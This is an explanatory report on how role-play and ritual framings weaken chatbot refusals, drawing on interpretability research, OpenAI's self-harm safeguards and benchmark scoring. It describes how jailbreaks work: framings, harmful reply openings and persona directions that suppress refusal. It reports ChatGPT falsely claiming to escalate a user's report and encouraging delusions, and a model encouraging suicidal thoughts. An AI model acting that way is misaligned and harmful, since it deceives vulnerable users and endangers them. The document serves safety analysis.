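A model that gives a harmful reply may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, explains that these failures need different fixes. Developers need more or better safety examples if the model missed the danger, but if it recognised the danger, they need to repair how it uses what it has recognised. They can't determine which failure occurred from the harmful reply or from refusal rates.

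Researchers can sometimes find out why framing changes a model's response by measuring the model's internal activity while it processes a request. Nearly all of this work uses open models, which anyone can download and inspect, so ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots may differ. None of the studies below tested a ritual framing.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Zhong and Li (2026) studied two small models in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers with 3,584 activations per token at each layer, or about 100,000 per token in total.

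A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the list. They run the model on two groups of messages, such as harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a direction, tracks the difference between the groups. For example, if each list had only two numbers, harmful requests might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The direction would then be (4, 0), and a new request would score high on it if its first number were high.

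A score like this shows only that the pattern and the concept are correlated. To test whether the pattern affects the model's behaviour, researchers add or remove it while the model runs and see whether the replies change. According to Zhong and Li, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single pattern, called "the refusal direction", controls refusal in chat models. Later researchers found several such patterns, so the term is a useful simplification.

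### Safety training that mostly changes the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had not been through safety training. For 330 harmful requests, they took a harmful answer that another model had written and measured, at each position k in that answer,

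KL(π_chat(next token | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(next token | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. The formula is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the training objective, but for one token at a time. If the chat version gives a 98% chance to a word that begins a refusal and the base version gives it 10%, with all other words counted as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.2. It is 0 when the two versions give the same probabilities.

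In both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Safety training had mainly changed how a reply begins. Llama-2's chat version opened with one of two stock refusals or apologies in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests.

Those openings alone prevented many harmful replies. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its reply with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A text predictor tends to continue a refusal that has already begun. The same tendency makes a harmful opening dangerous. When the researchers started the chat model's reply with part of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases.

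The probability of a harmful reply is the probability that the model starts to comply multiplied by the probability that it continues harmfully after that opening. With invented numbers, suppose safety training cuts the first probability from 50% to 1% but leaves the second at 90%. The total falls from 45% to 0.9%, and the model looks safe. If a framing then raises the probability of a compliant opening to 40%, the total rises to 36%, because the second probability is still 90%.

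Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. People who write example replies for training don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to write harmful text, so training almost never penalises such text.

To fix this, the researchers proposed adding the missing examples. They trained Llama-2 further on harmless requests and 256 harmful ones. The replies to the harmful requests sometimes began with harmful text and then switched to a refusal.

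| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun with harmful text | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Request with added text found by computer search (two test sets) | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
| Altered settings for how the model picks tokens (two test sets) | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair was less effective when someone deliberately retrained the model on harmful examples.

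Later researchers have extended the idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard training, including deep into a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) presents a model that assesses a conversation before answering, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety is merely a filter added at the end of training.

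These results fit the competing-objectives account, which predicts that the KL penalty preserves some of the base model's habits. Llama-2 and Gemma had kept most of them past the first few tokens. The results also support the mechanism proposed in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), that models tend to stay consistent with text already written.

A story or ceremony gives the model a natural way to begin its reply without refusing. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier invocations might have a similar effect, but Qi and colleagues measured only single replies to plain requests. They also tested old, small models, and current chatbots don't all refuse in stock phrases.

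### Registering harm without refusing

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content can still be detected in a model's activations well into a harmful reply, even as the model keeps writing. So a model can show the internal activity associated with harm without refusing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this separation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply. A few formatting markers that end the user's turn separate these two tokens. The researchers sorted plain requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then checked which requests had similar activations.

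At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not it refused them. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused still grouped with other harmless ones at that point. Just before the reply, the activations grouped by the model's behaviour instead, so a harmful request that it was about to answer looked like a harmless one.

Zhao and colleagues checked that the two directions do different things by asking the models whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They reported in their slides that in Llama 2 the two directions had a similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

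A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as refusing. One of the researchers who wrote the post agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow, in that it may produce words of refusal rather than a considered decision to decline. This fits what Qi and colleagues found about stock openings.

The researchers then examined jailbreaks that used added strings of text, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal fell overall, while the harm signal stayed strong for some of the prompts but not all. The clearest result was for persuasion, the category closest to an academic pretext. A detector that read Qwen2's own harm signal identified 75% of the persuasive prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The detector still missed a quarter of these prompts, so it is not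 a complete safeguard.

### Refusal under role-play

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) is the closest test of framing. It paired each of 920 harmful requests from two general safety benchmarks with a harmless request on the same topic and in the same form. It then put both versions into four role-play framings (academic, military, red-team and historical) and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). With the framings, refusal of the harmful requests fell from 41–99%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 0–10%.

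To see what had changed inside, the researchers measured how strongly a model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests. If r is the difference between the two averages without the framing and δ is the difference with it, the score is

ρ = (δ · r) ÷ (r · r)

A score of 1 means the separation along its original direction is as strong as it was without the framing, and a score of 0 means no separation remains along that direction.

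| Where the researchers measured | Framing removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Over the words of the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not the main comparison |
| At the markers that introduce the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The models still separated harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but little of that separation reached the point where the reply begins. These results come from three models and are averaged over the framings on one benchmark.

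This is strong evidence against the simplest form of mismatched generalisation, in which an unfamiliar framing stops the model from recognising a harmful request. A subtler form is still possible, in which the model learned to recognise harm in many contexts during pretraining, but safety training taught it to refuse harmful requests only in ordinary ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested parts of each framing separately. Adding a scenario to the task instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12. The larger effect of the instructions favours competing objectives over role-play as the main cause, at least for these prompts. But the persona was added last, when many replies were already harmful and there was less room for an increase.

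When the researchers added the missing pattern back at the start of the reply, the models began refusing again, and in some settings they refused every request. So the pattern affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it. But the perfect scores came from the same requests the researchers had used to find the pattern, and results on other requests were less consistent. One of the edits also increased refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, which makes it too crude to use in a product.

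For three of the models, the plain requests came with a system message that the framed ones lacked, so framing alone does not explain the fall in refusal. Gemma had no such difference and showed the same internal pattern. A model reads from left to right, so its activity at the request can't reflect instructions that come afterwards. Some of the drop between the two points may be a response to those instructions rather than a failure to carry the signal forward.

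*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a related result without role-play. A model refused some statements when they were presented alone, but did not refuse them after a change of wording, even when the user then returned to the original meaning. A difference remained inside the model, and correcting it restored refusal in 12 of 13 cases. The researchers had selected those cases because they showed the problem, so 12 of 13 is not a general success rate.

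If a model still recognises that a reframed request is harmful but no longer refuses it, an obvious remedy is to train the model to link recognition to refusal. *HARC* (2026) introduces a method for this and reports safer behaviour without a loss of general ability.

### Whether the harm signal covers self-harm

These studies mostly used requests about many kinds of harm, and self-harm may be different. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A signal learned from requests about weapons could therefore miss a request about self-injury.

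In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of four small open models to separate social media posts about self-harm from other posts. Classifiers that used each model's best layer ranked a self-harm post above an unrelated one 92–97% of the time in one set of posts but only 70–82% of the time in the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

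The posts they missed in the harder set mostly used figurative language, came from legal or news contexts, or referred to popular culture. False alarms were often posts about mental health advocacy. This is the best internal evidence that models might fail to recognize self-harm in a ritual conversation, where an injury can be described as an offering or a passage to another state. The evidence is still indirect, since the models were tiny by current standards and a simple classifier may overlook information that the model holds.

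A model that refused every time it recognized harm would still fail people who disclose suicidal thoughts, because they need a response. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One small model, Phi-4-mini, turned away or failed to engage with 21–28% of them. The researchers then built a refusal direction from other kinds of harmful request and found that it also predicted refusals of these disclosures, so the models may have been refusing people in distress through the same mechanism that blocks dangerous instructions.

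Suppressing that mechanism in two of the models made them engage more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes worse. Clinician-written instructions reduced both refusals and risky replies. Goel and colleagues tested disclosures rather than framed requests for information, but a user in a ritual conversation may be making both at once. Strengthening refusal alone could stop a model from giving harmful instructions but leave the person without help.

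### Drift away from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis*, the source of the earlier angel and demon comparison, measures how closely a model's activations resemble those of its default assistant persona, rather than harm or refusal. Lu and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions as the default assistant and in 275 roles. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Roles like consultant and evaluator are near the assistant end, and ghost and bard are near the other.

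The researchers call a model's movement away from its default persona "persona drift" and measure it by the model's position on the axis. To find out which conversations cause drift, they had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The models stayed close to the default when the subject was coding or writing help. They drifted furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, though nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Individual messages that revealed emotional vulnerability or asked for a particular literary voice also moved the models away from the default.

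Drift depended more on the user's latest message than on a slow build-up over the conversation. The message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Practical questions could reverse the drift. In one role-play conversation, Qwen kept giving unethical information until the user asked for several ordinary explanations. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeat runs.

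A model's distance from the default also predicted harm, though only moderately. In the test that included the angel and the demon, the correlation between the model's position after the first message and the rate of harmful replies to the second was 0.39–0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Moving away from that end seems to make bad characters possible without determining which character the model adopts.

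The researchers then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. If v is the axis, h is the model's activations at one layer and τ is a chosen floor, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Capping raises any position below a set floor to that floor. With a floor of 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 is unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The best settings did not reduce the models' combined performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

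That is a large improvement with no visible downside, but a 60% cut from the earlier rates of 65–89% still leaves harmful replies to roughly 26–35% of these prompts. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings partly by how well they did on these same kinds of test, which usually makes a result look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

The researchers also replayed a few longer conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, which responded cautiously at first but eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers selected these examples and did not present the capped replies as good crisis care.

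Anthropic, which helped run the project, suggests that developers could also monitor the axis to detect drift as it begins. Two later results complicate that idea:

- *Social Priors* (2026) adapted Qwen 3 32B to several descriptions of AI users. Every adapted version moved away from the Assistant end, but capping did not change the behaviour under study. Drift can therefore accompany a behaviour without causing it.
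- Zhong and Li found that a compliant persona has its own direction, almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis. When they strengthened it in Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell from 97% to 2%. Removing it in a later layer brought them back to 97%, while removing a random pattern did nothing. A model could apparently stay close to its default manner and still become too obliging.

Under the compliant persona, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent or only partly harmful, which qualifies Zhong and Li's result. The result still supports the role-play account, because it shows that persona patterns can prevent refusal and that correcting them can restore it. Zhong and Li also concluded that the model had still computed the refusal signal but failed to express it, which agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that recognition persists after refusal stops.

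### How the measurements bear on ritual conversations

The Assistant Axis may be relevant to the Molech conversations. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end of the axis, both began to speak in a mystical, theatrical style. When they pushed base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, towards the Assistant end, the models mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. Mystical speech may therefore be a sign that a model has moved far from its default.

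However, drift could explain the chants better than it explains the instructions. The reporter in The Atlantic's test received the instructions after asking a practical question, and practical questions tend to move a model back towards its assistant persona.

OpenAI could examine this directly in the ritual experiment outlined earlier by measuring the model's internal harm signal at the final question and its refusal signal at the start of the reply. Outsiders could do the same with an open model. If the ritual weakened the harm signal, the model would need safety examples in ceremonial language. If the harm signal stayed strong and only the refusal signal weakened, those examples might help less than training the model to refuse when the harm signal is strong.

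## What developers measured in real use and what they changed

Only a developer can see how its chatbot behaves across millions of private conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

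A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the model's safety doesn't degrade, because it contains more replies. If 1% of replies to a user at risk are harmful, and each reply is independent of the others, a conversation with 10 such replies has about a 10% chance of including at least one harmful reply, and a conversation with 200 has about an 87% chance. If safety does degrade, the 1% rate also rises as the conversation goes on. OpenAI gave no rates per reply in August. In October it reported that an updated model's safety held up better over long conversations with requests for self-harm instructions, which suggests that the older model's safety did degrade as conversations went on.

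OpenAI also described a failure that resembles the ritual case. A user who hasn't slept for two nights might say he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger, or treat the claim as play even though the user didn't present it that way, and then reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appear in 0.05% of messages. That 0.15% of users would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026.

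When an event is this rare, small errors in detection can change the estimate a lot. Take one million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) really show these signs, and a detector that finds 80% of them. The apparent share then depends on how often the detector wrongly flags everyone else. These numbers are invented:

| False alarm rate | Users correctly flagged | Users wrongly flagged | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
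| 0.05% | 1,200 | 499 | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 999 | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | 1,200 | 1,997 | 0.32% |

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the middle row, this gives 0.15%. But if the analyst assumed a false alarm rate of 0.05% when it was really 0.1%, the result would be 0.21%. To measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, analysts would have to hand-check roughly 15,000 users who show no signs of risk. OpenAI could do that, but it published neither error rate. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and warned that its estimates might change materially. The 0.15% figure is not a precise count, but it is good evidence that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT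 about suicide.

The estimate for users depends on explicit signs, which framing can remove. Someone who gives suicidal thoughts to a character, or describes an injury as an offering, may show none. If the detector misses those conversations, any failure rate that OpenAI calculates from flagged conversations will also exclude them.

### How much the October 2025 update helped

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. It reported the self-harm results in several ways, some of them in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a short technical document published the same day as the October 27 post.

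| What OpenAI measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with desired behaviour in more than 1,000 hard self-harm conversations | 77% | 91% |
| Safe replies in hard cases about self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Safe replies in hard cases about self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Undesired answers in clinicians' ratings (630 responses) | GPT-4o's rate, not given | 52% lower |
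| Replies in real use that did not fully comply | Rate not given | An estimated 65% lower |

The first three rows compare automated graders' scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. On the first test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. For instructions, the result closest to the ritual case, the share of hard cases that produced an unsafe reply fell from 19.5% to 11%.

OpenAI didn't publish the rate that fell by 65%. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many failures. A reply can presumably fall short of full compliance without containing instructions, for instance by giving a poor crisis referral. OpenAI attributed the improvement to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so the 65% figure doesn't measure the effect of the model's training alone.

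The choice of test cases may also have exaggerated the October gains, because OpenAI built its hard tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible requests, but on different ones. A test made only from the first model's failures would make the second look far better, even though neither is safer overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later acknowledged this effect, saying that older models' low scores on some jailbreak tests were expected because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. The estimate from real use is less affected by this problem and also shows an improvement, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

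More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed or rated replies, or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving self-harm, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is

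κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each called half the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48, which is moderate. If each called only 20% undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.19, which is poor. OpenAI described the reliability as fair but did not publish the figures needed to calculate kappa. Random disagreement would usually obscure a difference between two models, but a shared preference for the newer model's style could create one. OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

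### Judging the reply instead of the request

GPT-5, which launched in August 2025, was the first of these repairs to reach users, because OpenAI had trained it with safe completion. The older refusal training depends on recognising a harmful request. If a framing disguises the request, training can end up favouring a full answer, because a full answer is right for a harmless request. Safe completion moves the decision to the content of the reply. The table is a simplified picture of the incentives this implies, not OpenAI's actual scoring:

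| Reply to a framed request | Refusal training, danger recognised | Refusal training, danger missed | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Favoured | Discouraged | Safe, but less helpful than it could be |
| Helps and leaves out the dangerous part | Discouraged | Acceptable | Favoured |
| Includes working instructions | Discouraged | Favoured | Discouraged |

This should reduce competing objectives, because the model can continue a story and stay safe in the same reply. It should also help when the user's intent is unclear, since the dangerous part of a reply is harmful whoever asks for it. It helps less with mismatched generalisation. A grader trained without examples of injuries described in ceremonial language could miss the danger in the reply as easily as in the request.

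The August version of GPT-5 already had this training but still failed 19.5% of the hard cases about instructions, so the training was not enough on its own. Stamatis and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 suggest the same.

### Sending the conversation to another model

Routing changes which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. This would happen when a conversation showed signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

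By October, OpenAI had changed where it sent conversations with signs of distress. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), they now went to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI said it did this to provide helpful replies more quickly. Speed matters to someone in a crisis, but in September OpenAI had justified rerouting these conversations by the value of extra reasoning.

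Routing can only help with conversations that the system recognises as sensitive. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary model gives harmful replies to 20% of dangerous requests, however they are framed, and the safer model to 5%. If the router sends 90% of plain requests but only 10% of ritual requests to the safer model, the rate of harmful replies falls to 6.5% for plain requests and 18.5% for ritual ones. Both rates are lower than before, but routing has created a gap of 12 percentage points between them. Any fix that depends on users expressing distress can widen the gap between framings in this way.

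### Carrying earlier signs of risk forward

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes meant to address danger that is visible only across several messages or chats. The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within one conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations to withhold details, calm the situation or suggest something safer.

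Safety summaries address uncertainty about intent because they could make a user's past disclosure visible in a new chat. In the earlier example of 10,000 people asking for dark fictional detail, such a disclosure raised the chance that a user was at risk from 1% to 34%. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but did not specify how long. The length matters because the disclosures alleged in the Raine case came eleven days and more than three months before the fictional claim.

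OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases within long single conversations, and a 39% improvement across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. The tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply in simulated high-risk conversations, not how many users were helped or injuries prevented.

OpenAI left out the starting rates, but the figures still set a limit on them. If 50% is a relative gain, safe replies might have risen from 60% to 90% of cases, and the starting rate can't have been above 67%, because the final rate can't pass 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. On either reading, the earlier system missed the intended reply in at least a third of these difficult cases. (If OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, no such limit applies.)

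Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a novelist as suicidal in later chats. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't test cases like the novelist's.

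### Which repairs fit a ritual conversation

Several of OpenAI's fixes rely on signs of distress, so they would have little to detect if a user asked about an ancient god, accepted a ceremony, and never mentioned distress.

| Repair | Cause it mainly addresses | Likely help in this ritual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | Competing objectives | Most, if training covers injury in ceremonial language |
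| Routing | A default model that handles distress badly | Little, because no stated distress triggers it |
| Training on context within a conversation | Missed signs of intent, long conversations | Some, once a planned injury appears |
| Safety summaries | Disclosures missing from the current chat | None without an earlier sign of risk |
| Adjusted classifier thresholds | Classifiers that underrate severity | Some, if the classifier recognises the injury |

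Safe completion comes first because it is the only change that doesn't need evidence about the user. A curious television viewer and a person in despair would both get the history of the god but no instructions. The adjusted thresholds are from OpenAI's August post, which acknowledged that some content wasn't blocked because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

None of these changes directly stops ChatGPT from offering another ceremony or treating nervousness as a good sign. The October 2025 rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs is relevant, but OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for its effect on religious role-play.

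OpenAI may also lose users if it makes ChatGPT less encouraging. According to a New York Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, its product head, Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure in October 2025, and the new GPT-5 was not connecting emotionally enough with users. The company wanted to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025), the psychologist Johanna Löchner said more broadly that such companies are interested in maximising use rather than in users' health. These incentives are a reason to want outside checks on a company that defines both the desired behaviour and what counts as failure, though they don't show that OpenAI weakened a safeguard.

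### Results from the 2026 system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated August 6, gives detailed self-harm scores for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the tests at the lowest reasoning settings, and it ran the hard-case tests without the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. The table gives the percentage of replies that broke no policy.

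| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases based on real use | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Hard cases under the rules for teenagers | 95.8% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Long conversations with simulated adversarial users | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to ritual conversations because its simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and can accept if the model offers something dangerous. Most tests fix the earlier messages and grade only the final reply, so they would miss a ceremony that ChatGPT had proposed itself.

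On that test, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were unsafe, up from 3.3%. OpenAI acknowledged that the regression was statistically significant but released the model, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It promised to monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy.

Both results could be correct. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the online trial may have been too small to detect a change in such rare conversations. With 100,000 users on each model, the 0.15% estimate implies about 150 people per group showing explicit signs of suicidal intent. If harmful replies reached 1% of them on the old model and 3% on the new one, OpenAI would expect one or two cases against four or five, which is too small a difference to distinguish reliably from chance. With 10 million users on each model, it would expect 150 against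 450 and would almost certainly detect the difference. OpenAI did not give the size of its trial, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the result is.

The GPT-6 Astra card followed in September. OpenAI tested self-harm conversations in which the user's intent is typically clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. It compared results with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs across chats, and reported significant gains with the safeguard on every set. It also reported that Astra responded more safely to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, so over-refusal does not explain the improvement.

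In its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI listed jailbreak results for non-violent crime, violence, abuse and hate, and sexual content, but not self-harm. Astra's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covered biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. Models that resist jailbreaks in these categories may not resist those involving self-harm.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to a summary of the November system card by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The finding was about jailbreaks in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that September's self-harm gains still apply to the newest models.

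The scores don't show a clear trend over time either. OpenAI has variously counted replies that fully comply, replies that are not unsafe, and replies that match an intended response, and it warns against comparing scores from different system cards. It could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its starting rates and letting an outside group hold a fixed set of test conversations, neither of which would require releasing anyone's private chats. If the set included plain, fictional and ritual versions of each request, the tests would also measure the effect of framing directly.

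### Human review after a harmful reply

People at OpenAI read some conversations that its systems flag. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations where a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI said trained reviewers help decide whether to notify a parent.

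A tiny OpenAI team assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing content, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. One worker, Sarah, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

If 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, OpenAI would need about 3,200 reviewers working 35 hours a week. About 32 could do it if software first picked out the most serious 1%, but reviewers would then see only the conversations it selected, and it might miss a ritual conversation without crisis language.

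Even a reviewer who acts quickly usually sees a harmful reply after the user has read it. Alerts to parents can also fail, as testers found on teenage accounts in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

ChatGPT may also promise a review that it has no way to arrange. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT. It encouraged the man's delusions for nearly a month. When he wanted to report this, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI. Adler applied OpenAI's own safety tools to ChatGPT's messages, and they repeatedly flagged them. The case involved grandiose beliefs, not self-harm, but the same false promise could leave a suicidal user waiting for help that nobody has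 sent.

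## Benchmarks and outside tests of released chatbots

OpenAI designed, ran and graded most of the tests behind the improvements it has reported. Outsiders can also test a released chatbot, usually with a benchmark or test suite, which is a set of requests or simulated users with a rule for scoring the replies. The scoring rule can affect the results as much as the choice of chatbot.

### From replies to a score

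The simplest rule counts a reply as harmful unless it contains the usual wording of a refusal. A computer can apply this rule to thousands of replies at almost no cost. But a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing dangerous, perhaps because it is incoherent or the story never reaches the subject. The opposite error, counting a harmful reply as a refusal, is worse for self-harm. If the list of refusal phrases includes "I'm sorry", a reply that opens with "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then gives instructions would count as a refusal.

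Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed scoring how useful a reply would be to someone who wanted to do harm. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

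where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes a dark scene with little practical detail, and the grader rates it 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. The rescaled ratings are 0.25 and 0.5, so the score is (1 − 0) × (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.375. The table compares the two rules on four invented replies:

| Reply | Keyword rule | Specific (1–5) | Convincing (1–5) | StrongREJECT score |
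|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an offer of help | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Incoherent text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark scene with little practical detail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Scene with working instructions | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.875 |

The keyword rule gives an average of 0.75 and StrongREJECT gives 0.31, although only one reply is clearly dangerous.

To check their grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies, most of them responses to jailbreaks. On the scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule's harm scores were 0.48 too high on average, while their grader's were 0.01 too high. The keyword rule also tended to rank more effective jailbreaks below less effective ones. One reason is that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training often lowered the quality of its answers.

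StrongREJECT corrected a mistake, but it suits self-harm poorly. None of its six categories of request covers self-harm. A curt refusal to a suicidal person gets the best possible score. A reply that romanticises death without practical detail, like the lullaby in the lawsuit over Austin Gordon's death, would also get a low harm score.

### How the grader changes the framing effect

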